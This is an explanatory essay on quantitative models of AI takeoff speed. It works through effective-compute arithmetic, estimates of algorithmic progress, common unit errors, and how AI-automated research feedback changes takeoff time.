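# Combining compute, hardware, algorithmic progress and research feedback into a distribution of AI takeoff times

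## What a takeoff model calculates

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI advances from one level of capability to a much higher one. A short takeoff would leave little time to study the systems that come just before the most dangerous ones, and would give few early warnings that might lead companies and governments to agree on a response. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists both among its reasons for studying takeoff speed. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so estimates of its length come from models.

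A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns estimates about chips, spending and research into a number of years. Many of these models start with how much more computing it would take to train the more capable system than the less capable one, measured in orders of magnitude, and divide that by the number of orders of magnitude that available computing grows each year. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to estimate the inputs and to account for the possibility that AI will speed up the research that improves it.

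### Which milestones?

Takeoff time is the calendar time between two capability milestones, so an estimate needs to specify both. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run the AI copies that would replace every human now doing it.

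Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could meet a 5% threshold, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. Twenty per cent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra world output, since labour earns about half of a $100 trillion world economy. He also considered measuring takeoff from the year world output grows at 5% to the year it grows at 30%. Growth is easy to observe, but AI could become far more capable long before the change showed up in the statistics.

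Other modellers start and stop the clock later. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts at an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Possible endpoints include AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "takeoff" only for the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence.

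These intervals only partly overlap, and the choice among them can change the estimated takeoff time by a large factor. Davidson's median for going from 20% to 100% of tasks is three years, while his best guess for going from there to superintelligence is less than one year. Either figure could be quoted as his estimate of takeoff time.

The phrase "takeoff speed" is also confusing because some authors use it for a duration and others for a rate. Davidson's tables report it in years, so a larger number means a slower takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, discussed in the next part, reports it in growth per year, so a larger number means a faster takeoff.

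All of these milestones concern what AI could do. The slide deck separates this capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's effects on the world increase. Caution, regulation and the slow reorganisation of workplaces would make impact lag behind capabilities. Davidson generally expects this lag, but allows that AI well above human level might remove the obstacles to its own deployment, and much of the impact could then arrive at once.

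### Why the factors of effective compute multiply

Researchers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI system in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two training runs with the same FLOP can produce systems of very different quality if one uses better algorithms. Effective compute accounts for this difference by multiplying physical training compute by software quality. In Davidson's example, one FLOP used with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten FLOP used with 2020 software, which would mean that software quality had risen tenfold.

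Software and hardware contributions multiply because of how software quality is defined. Suppose a new training method reaches a given level of performance with a tenth of the operations that the old method needed. A laboratory that can run 10²⁴ operations now gets the performance that previously required 10²⁵, and a laboratory that can run 10²⁵ gets what previously required 10²⁶. The discovery is equivalent to ten times as many extra operations for the larger laboratory. If the contributions added instead, the discovery would be equivalent to the same number of extra operations for every laboratory. Multiplying them assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

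Physical compute is a product too. With more chips, or with chips that each do more, the number of operations rises in proportion. This gives the form of the equation that the worked example below uses:

effective compute = quantity of chips × hardware efficiency × software quality

Davidson instead divides physical compute into dollars spent on the largest training run and FLOP per dollar, which multiply to give FLOP. Either division works if the units match. Combining growth in the number of chips with growth in FLOP per dollar, however, would count a fall in chip prices twice, once as more chips bought and once as more FLOP per dollar. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also includes the length of training runs, which earlier forecasters had left out, as another factor in physical compute.

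Effective compute is less well defined than its formula suggests. AI Futures Project points out in its August 2026 update that someone has to choose a test of performance before they can say that one algorithm needs a tenth of the compute of another "for the same performance". The group adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Davidson's framework relies heavily on that idea. He assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that all later algorithmic progress lowers that amount. His framework does not include data and training environments as separate inputs.

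### From a product to a number of years

Quantities that multiply become quantities that add once one takes their logarithms:

log(effective compute) = log(chips) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software quality)

Takeoff models usually measure growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, so a hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs and a doubling is about 0.3. The distance of a takeoff is the number of OOMs of effective compute between its two milestones. If the later system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the earlier one, the distance is 4 OOMs, whatever the starting level.

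The growth rate of a factor is the yearly increase in its logarithm. Since the logarithms add at every moment, their yearly increases add as well, and the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Takeoff time then follows in the way that a travel time follows from a road's length:

takeoff time = distance ÷ average speed

Suppose, for illustration, that the distance is 4 OOMs and that each year the quantity of chips grows by a factor of 3.3, hardware efficiency by a factor of 1.4 and software quality by a factor of 3.

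| Factor | Growth per year | OOMs per year | OOMs gained in 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of chips | 3.3× | 0.519 | 1.82 |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.4× | 0.146 | 0.51 |
| Software quality | 3× | 0.477 | 1.67 |
| Effective compute | 13.9× | 1.142 | 4.00 |

The speed is 1.14 OOMs a year, so takeoff between two milestones 4 OOMs apart takes 4 divided by 1.14, or 3.5 years. Multiplying the growth factors directly gives the same result: over 3.5 years, the number of chips grows by a factor of about 66, hardware efficiency by 3.25 and software quality by 47, for a combined factor of about 10,000, or 4 OOMs.

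The formula uses an average growth rate because the actual rate changes along the way. Davidson begins with a hand calculation that leaves out any contribution from AI to research. In it, the largest training run at first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to it. Growth drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year once that share can no longer rise. The average is about 0.5, so a distance of 4 OOMs takes eight years.

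The average speed has to be weighted by time. Suppose that in the worked case the speed doubles from 1.14 to 2.28 OOMs a year after the first 2 of the 4 OOMs. The simple average of those speeds, 1.71, would suggest a takeoff of 2.3 years. But the first 2 OOMs take 1.75 years and the last 2 take 0.88, a total of 2.6. The slower speed lasts longer, so it counts for more in the average. In an accelerating takeoff, the early part accounts for most of the calendar time.

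Some authors use years to measure an amount of progress, which readers can mistake for calendar time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has fully automated AI research. It restates this as 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the pace quickened, the same improvement would take less calendar time.

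Capability can also be measured in other units. The AI Futures Project now displays its forecasts by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It models the index as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each OOM adds a constant number of points. The project estimates current growth at 15 points a year. If that matched the 1.14 OOMs a year of the worked case, one OOM would be worth about 13 points and the 4-OOM distance about 53 points. Dividing 53 by 15 again gives 3.5 years, because the distance and the speed are converted to points at the same rate.

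*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post about whether a pause in AI research could make a later takeoff more violent, uses the logarithmic sum in its simplest form. It sets capability equal to log investment plus log hardware efficiency plus log software efficiency, and assumes that an explosive takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36, the equivalent of 10³⁶ operations. Because the threshold is fixed, a larger contribution from investment means a smaller one from hardware or software. If developers spend heavily and reach the threshold early, more software improvement is still undiscovered at that point.

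The post's main conclusion depends on what happens to this remainder. The post assumes that the room for growth in each factor shrinks each year by a set percentage of what is left. Before the threshold, the percentage is the same for all three factors. After it, each percentage rises to a level that depends on how long that kind of improvement takes to put in place. Software has the most room for growth and uses it up fastest. Tripling the pre-takeoff rate of investment then raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year. If the model also assumes that a larger training computer can later run more copies of the AI as researchers, the rise is from 24 to 52. The post chooses several parameters arbitrarily and describes its figures as "much more illustrative than predictive", which seems right. A commenter objected that the room for more spending is not fixed, since it doubles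 every couple of years as chip production grows. The model also outputs a speed, which does not directly give a takeoff time. Room for growth that shrinks by a constant percentage never reaches zero, so the takeoff has no definite end until someone adds a second milestone.

### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

People often call takeoff models multiplicative, and the word can refer to two different equations. One is the product that defines effective compute at a given moment. The other is the formula for takeoff time, which is a ratio, so that its logarithm is a difference:

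log(takeoff time) = log(distance) − log(speed)

In the slide deck's scenarios, takeoff time is the distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs) divided by the speed in OOMs per year. The aggressive case covers 1 OOM at 2 a year and takes half a year. The median case covers 3.5 OOMs at 1.3 a year and takes about three years, and the conservative case covers 8 OOMs at 0.5 a year and takes 16 years. The conservative case takes 32 times as long as the aggressive one because its distance is 8 times as long and its speed is a quarter as high. Modest disagreements about each input can therefore produce a very wide range of durations if the long distances are paired with the low speeds.

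Confusing the two equations leads to mistakes about how much an input matters. Chips, hardware and software multiply in the formula for effective compute, but their growth rates add to make the speed, so doubling the growth rate of software alone does not halve the takeoff time. In the worked case, doubling software's rate from 0.477 OOMs a year raises the total from 1.14 to 1.62 and cuts takeoff time from 3.5 years to 2.5. Halving the time would require doubling the total rate or halving the distance.

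Distance is also easy to misread, because it is already a logarithm. If the later milestone needs ten times more effective compute than the modeller thought, the distance in the worked case grows from 4 OOMs to 5. Takeoff time grows by a quarter, or less than a year, to 4.4 years. If the original distance had been 1 OOM, the same error would have doubled the takeoff time.

### Research feedback changes a rate

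AI systems already help with AI research, an effect called research feedback. In a takeoff model, research feedback multiplies the growth rates of the factors that make up effective compute, such as chips, hardware and software. Including it as another factor would count the same gain twice, because this research produces better software and better chips, which are already in the equation.

Doubling software quality once adds 0.3 OOMs. In the worked case, this brings the later milestone forward by about three months, whether the distance is 4 OOMs or 8. Doubling the rate of software progress for the whole takeoff brings the milestone forward by about a year over 4 OOMs and two years over 8, because the gain grows with time.

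Feedback can act on more than one rate. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes three loops through which AI that automates more tasks attracts more investment, makes compute cheaper and improves algorithms. Its tentative estimates for the decade before takeoff are 0.5 orders of magnitude of growth a year from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms, about 1 in all. During takeoff, the estimates for cheaper compute and algorithms double to 0.2 and 0.8, but the estimate for spending falls to 0.3 as budgets and chip supply reach their limits, so the total rises only to 1.3.

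Takeoff models developed in two steps. The first was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report forecast when someone would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system would need, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to project when that much would be available. Astral Codex Ten describes the last step as "simple division". The projection covered the gap of about twelve orders of magnitude between the largest training run of 2020 and the requirement, so it gave a timeline to transformative AI and not a takeoff time. The growth rates were set outside the model, so in the model AI had no effect on the pace of research as it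 approached the threshold.

Davidson kept the three factors and made their growth rates respond to research effort, including effort by AI. Astral Codex Ten describes this as adding a term for self-improvement, though algebraically it is closer to replacing constants with quantities that change as effective compute rises. His best-guess simulation takes about five years to cover the same 4 OOMs that took eight years in the hand calculation. Takeoff time is still distance divided by average speed, but the speed now depends on how much of the distance AI has already covered, so past trends no longer give the average.

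## Estimating the distance and the growth rates

A takeoff model needs to start from past trends because they show how fast a takeoff would be at first, before AI has added much to research. Researchers can estimate the growth rates of chips, hardware and software from past training runs, prices and test scores. They have no comparable record for estimating the distance, because nobody has built the system at its endpoint.

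### How far apart are the milestones?

The slide deck's estimates of the distance range from 1 to 8 OOMs. At the worked case's speed, covering that distance would take from about ten months to seven years.

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates what another OOM of effective compute would add once AI already matches top human researchers. He guesses that it would give three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and better at its job by about 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much ability varies among people in one profession, and someone one standard deviation above the median outperforms 84% of them. The 4 OOMs in the worked case would then give 81 times as many copies, running 2.4 times as fast, with a gain in ability of almost 5 standard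 deviations. In a profession of two million people, that is roughly the gap between the median member and the best one.

A takeoff model needs the reverse conversion, from standard deviations to OOMs. Greenblatt suggests that the best few researchers at an AI company might stand about 3 standard deviations above its median employee. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the distance from AI that matches the median employee to AI that matches the best researchers would be 2.5 OOMs. The evidence for 1.2 is thin. Greenblatt compares the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he puts 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart, on human exams. The gain was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. The relationship between brain size and IQ would suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, would suggest 2 to 4. At 6 standard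 deviations per OOM, the distance would be half an OOM.

The choice of scale also matters, especially for a takeoff that ends at superintelligence. Greenblatt considered measuring ability by rank, with each OOM improving the AI's rank by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th best in a profession to 50th. He thinks this scale makes progress above the human range look too slow. In his view, the best Go system anyone could train today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, yet might be only 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where AI overtook human champions.

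Even the distance between two existing systems is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Converting that gap into effective compute requires knowing how much the score rises when a developer increases only compute. The paper estimates this from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which comes in several sizes trained with the same recipe. Its average figure implies that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 2.7 OOMs apart, while figures from single generations imply gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 OOMs.

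A modeller could instead estimate a gap from how long AI took to cross it. If AI had taken two years to get from the level of the median employee to that of the best researchers, and effective compute grew about 15-fold a year, which is Greenblatt's figure for the recent pace, the gap would be about 2.4 OOMs. The modeller would have to adjust for any speed-up from AI itself, since a year in which AI tripled the pace of progress counts as three ordinary years. This method works only for gaps that AI has already crossed, so the modeller would still have to guess the remaining distance, though the earlier gaps could inform that guess.

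### Chips and hardware efficiency

Estimates of physical compute usually start from the FLOP used in the largest training runs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses growth of 4.5 times a year, based on a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI that gave a range of 4 to 5. In the worked case, chips and hardware efficiency together grow 4.6 times a year. Raising this growth rate from 4 to 5 shortens the case's takeoff time only from 3.7 years to 3.4.

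That total is easier to estimate than its two parts. If a modeller finds the growth in chips by dividing 4.5 by the gain in hardware efficiency, the result also includes the effects of longer training runs and better use of each chip. A modeller can instead start from spending. Tadepalli cites growth of 3.7 times a year in spending on compute, and another Epoch AI analysis from 2024 found that AI hardware delivers about 30% more performance per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.8 times a year, which is fairly close to 4.5, though spending on compute probably covers much more than the largest training run.

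The hardware figure of 1.3 applies when growth is measured in spending, whereas the worked case uses 1.4, which applies to a number of chips. Hardware efficiency improves slowly compared with the other factors, so an error here has little effect on the result. Using 1.3 instead of 1.4 lengthens the worked case from 3.5 to 3.6 years.

A bigger doubt is whether training compute has kept growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that surveys estimates of software progress, says that capabilities improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". Developers may have moved chips from large training runs to experiments and to running their models, so their total stock of chips could still have grown. But if the quantity of chips used for training stopped growing in the worked case, while hardware and software kept improving as before,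 the takeoff would last 6.4 years.

### What counts as software progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for at least three rates. Only growth in training efficiency at the frontier belongs in the sum of growth rates, because it directly raises the leading system's effective compute. This is how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls for frontier developers.

Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run a trained model. It matters for research feedback because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support, and Tadepalli compares it to population growth. Developers can improve it without any new idea by training a smaller model for longer, which uses more compute in training and less for each answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 1 to 2 OOMs of extra training compute can save about 1 OOM of inference compute. Including that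 saving in the sum would count a loss of training efficiency as a gain.

The rate of catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less training compute. They already know that the capability is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Catch-up rates help to predict how soon a dangerous capability will spread, but using them in a takeoff model would probably make the predicted takeoff too fast, because the leading developer has no better model to copy.

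Catch-up is the easiest of these to measure from training records because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, and developers rarely run that experiment.

### Why the estimates disagree

For years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was a factor of about 3 per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper studied how well 231 models predicted text, and assumed that each year's ideas multiplied the effective size of a model and of its training data by a constant factor. Ho and colleagues later estimated the rate from their combined capability score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined the cost of running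 models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, examined the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to match an existing capability.

| Estimate | What it measures | Models from | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training efficiency | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
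| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training efficiency | up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Training efficiency | up to 2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference efficiency, without hardware gains | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.22× | 1.54–6.75× (90%) |
| MIRI | Catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%), around a forecast of 20× |
| Epoch AI | Training efficiency, personal best guess | recent | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

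The range in the first row comes from a recalculation with newer data. The original range was much narrower, about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

Similar growth rates do not necessarily support one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's figure is about training compute, while Gundlach and colleagues' is about running costs over 19 months. Both could be right, and either could change without the other changing.

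Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from having very little data. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6. But they estimated k from three LLaMA generations with only four models each. The second generation gives a factor of 4 a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

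MIRI's method picks a capability level, finds the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them, so it doesn't need k. This makes it sensitive to single models. The slopes in MIRI's post range from 2 times a year at one capability level to 30,000 times a year at another. The median is 16 times a year, and the weighted average, with weights that the author chose, is about 60. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

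A commenter argued that MIRI's result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 times, while the median stayed at 16 times. The commenter withdrew that claim but still objected that the results vary too much with choices that should not matter. He too expected rapid catch-up, forecasting a 13-fold fall in compute at one capability level over the following year. The median seems the better summary of this data, because one unusual model can change the average so much.

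The estimate for inference also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of running GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from published prices and the amount of text each model processes. They use open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They get their figure of 3.22 times a year after dropping every model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. If they keep all the open-weight models, the figure is 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got worse. They suggest that many developers were aiming for things other than a cheap GPQA score, such as quick responses. That is plausible, and only the best available models matter for the frontier.

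Harder tasks also tend to show faster progress. In the same study, prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why something similar happens with training compute in image recognition. Early methods can pass an easy test with more compute, so software seems to matter little. They might need an enormous amount of compute to pass a hard test, so software seems to explain almost all of the gain.

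The older estimate may be too low because it leaves out post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training progress is a factor of 3 a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying this by the factor of 3 for the earlier stage of training would give 9, close to Epoch AI's best guess. The estimate may also be too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. The 2024 paper also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and a critic has calculated that dropping this assumption could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower.

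It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from algorithms. Epoch AI thinks that better training data may account for most of it, and that some gains appear only at large scale. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, so this part of "software" growth may depend more on spending than on new ideas.

### Errors in the units

Good estimates still give a wrong answer if their units do not match. The easiest mistake is to count hardware twice. "Compute growth" usually means growth in FLOP, which already includes better chips. If someone enters the worked case's 4.6 times a year as growth in the number of chips, then adds growth of 1.4 times a year for hardware efficiency, the calculated speed rises from 1.14 to 1.29 OOMs a year and the takeoff time falls from 3.5 to 3.1 years.

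Mixing logarithm bases causes larger errors. Economists usually report growth rates in natural logarithms, while distances in OOMs use base 10. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives one estimate of progress in computer vision as 0.4 a year, and Tadepalli gives the same estimate as 0.92. The two figures are equivalent because a number's natural logarithm is 2.303 times its base-10 logarithm. In the worked case, software that improves threefold each year contributes 0.477 in base 10 and 1.099 in natural logarithms. Adding 1.099 to the other two rates, which are in base 10, would wrongly cut the estimated takeoff time to 2.3 years.

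A 30% fall in cost is a larger improvement than a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues remove hardware progress by assuming that costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But in the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. This correction would raise their estimate from 3.22 to 3.54 times a year, a small change compared with their confidence interval.

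A mismatch between the periods that rates come from is harder to spot, because the units look right. Tadepalli acknowledges that his data on research staff start in late 2022, while his main data on inference efficiency start in April 2024. The capability score of Ho and colleagues shows how much this kind of mismatch can matter. At the frontier, the score rose by about 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. A modeller might estimate software's contribution by taking the later figure and subtracting compute's contribution over the whole record, about 0.27 a year. This gives 0.42 a year, compared with the 0.30 that Ho and colleagues report. The higher figure raises software growth from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 12, and would shorten the worked case from 2.8 years to 2.3. Some of the difference may be real, since reasoning models arrived in the later period, but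 the subtraction also credits software with any acceleration in compute.

### The worked case at four software rates

The table changes only the worked case's software rate, which is 3 times a year.

| Software growth per year | Software, OOMs per year | Total, OOMs per year | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.176 | 0.841 | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 0.477 | 1.142 | 3.5 years |
| 6× | 0.778 | 1.443 | 2.8 years |
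| 16× | 1.204 | 1.869 | 2.1 years |

The highest software rate is more than ten times the lowest, but the longest takeoff is only 2.2 times the shortest. Chips and hardware alone would cover the distance in six years, which limits how much a low software rate can lengthen the takeoff.

Of these four rates, 6 times a year is the most suitable for a takeoff model, because it describes recent models at the frontier of capability. Three times a year looks low for current systems, since the data behind it stop in 2023 and exclude post-training. MIRI's figure of 16 times a year lies within the range that Ho and colleagues find for the frontier, but it is a catch-up rate, so it is not good evidence that the frontier moves that fast.

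The table may still exaggerate how much the disagreement matters, because it keeps the distance fixed. Suppose a modeller measures the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the capability score of Ho and colleagues. With the average value of k, the gap is 2.7 OOMs and software improves 6 times a year. With the lower value from LLaMA 3.1, the gap is 3.8 OOMs and software improves 20 times a year. Given the worked case's growth in chips and hardware, crossing the gap takes 1.9 years either way, because a lower k increases the distance and the overall growth rate by about the same proportion. The errors cancel only if the modeller uses the same k for both, so combining a distance from one source with a software rate from another can produce a takeoff time that neither source would support.

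## Adding AI's contribution to AI research

The worked case assumes that software improves threefold every year throughout the takeoff. That is unlikely if AI does a growing share of the research. To let the rate change, a model needs an equation for how research effort improves software and an assumption about how much research effort the better software can then supply.

### The equation for research progress

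Most work on this question uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of fitting it to data and try them on several kinds of software. For software quality S and research input E, the equation is:

dS/dt = θ × E^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software quality rises, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

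growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Doubling the pace would then take four times as many researchers.

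The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as software improves. If β is 0, a fixed research staff improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth halves each time software quality doubles. If β is above 1, the absolute gains also shrink as software improves.

Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of the economic literature relevant to these exponents. One found that a larger stock of ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find, which suggests a low β. The other found that extra research input has fairly strong diminishing returns at any one time, which suggests a λ well below 1. Both reviews cover research in general, so they are weak evidence about AI.

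The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When software grows at a constant percentage rate, the gain from more research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research input E equals β times the growth rate of software S. This makes r the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5, and a company has to quadruple its research input every year to double software quality every year.

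The equation may therefore explain why software has kept improving even though β is probably above zero. Companies have been hiring quickly and buying far more chips for experiments. If they stopped expanding, progress would slow unless something else supplied the extra research.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI has taken over all research on AI software, and that the stock of chips is fixed. If software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. Research input E then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

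growth rate of S = g × (S/S₀)^(λ−β)

S₀ is software quality when AI takes over the research, and g is the growth rate at that moment. From then on, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the problems are harder. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

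Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives human population as a historical case of such a loop. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only the 40 years to around 2000 to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land and find better ways to farm it, so food production more than doubled when the population did. Forethought expects any such acceleration to stop eventually, because r falls below 1 as a system approaches its physical limits.

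The assumption that research input rises in proportion to software quality is questionable because it treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They therefore let research input rise with S to the power c, so that acceleration requires c × r to exceed 1. If better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, c might be well above 1. If software improves the efficiency of training much faster than the efficiency of running the trained model, c could be below 1. The calculations that follow set c to 1.

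AI is also unlikely to take over every research task at once. In a simple model where AI performs a share f of the tasks and a fixed number of humans perform the rest, research input rises with S to the power f. Progress then accelerates by itself only if f × r exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, AI would have to perform more than 83% of the tasks. With less automation, AI would still speed up research, but each improvement would lead to a smaller one.

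### How long the loop takes

The same equation gives a takeoff time, which is easiest to find in natural logarithms. Write x for the progress made so far, measured as the increase in ln S, and k for λ−β. The speed of progress is then g × exp(kx), and the time needed for a small further step dx is the step divided by the speed:

dt = exp(−kx) dx / g

Adding up these steps from zero to a distance Δ gives:

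takeoff time = (1 − exp(−kΔ)) / (k × g)

When k is zero, the speed never changes and the formula reduces to Δ/g, or distance divided by speed.

In the worked case, the distance of 4 OOMs is 9.21 in natural logarithms, and the software rate of 3 times a year is 1.099. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that AI makes software progress five times as fast when it takes over the research, so that m is 5 and g is 5.49 a year. Physical compute is fixed, so software has to cover all 4 OOMs, which would take 8.4 years at its original rate. The table shows the time with the speed-up for four values of r.

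| r | β | k | First OOM | Fourth OOM | All 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.1 years | 200 years | 242 years |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.0 months | 5.0 months | 1.68 years |
| 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.17 years |
| 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 3.4 months | 9 days | 0.49 years |

A published range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Although each end is a factor of three from the centre, raising r to 3.6 makes the takeoff 2.4 times shorter, while lowering r to 0.4 makes it about 200 times longer.

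This asymmetry arises because each OOM takes 10^(−k) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, each OOM takes less time than the last, so most of the total comes from the first one or two, whose length depends mainly on the initial speed g. Raising r further therefore shortens the takeoff only a little. Even with no diminishing returns, which would make r infinite, the takeoff would last 0.36 years. When r is below 1, each OOM takes longer than the last, and nothing limits the increase. At r = 0.4, each OOM takes 5.6 times as long as the one before, and the fourth accounts for more than 80% of the total.

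The 242-year figure assumes that companies add no chips for two centuries, so it isn't a forecast. In the worked case, chips and hardware would cover the 4 OOMs in six years without any help from software. The figure does indicate that a software feedback loop this weak soon stops mattering. With r at 0.4, software progress would start at five times its old pace and slow back to the old pace within a year. It would gain a little less than 1 OOM in that year, about twice what the old pace would have delivered.

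r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how sharply, since k equals λ × (1 − 1/r). With r at 0.4, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the 242 years to 15, while raising it to 1 gives more than 120,000 years. With r at 3.6, the same two changes give 0.82 and 0.25 years. A modeller who takes r and λ from different sources should therefore check that they are consistent, particularly when r might be below 1.

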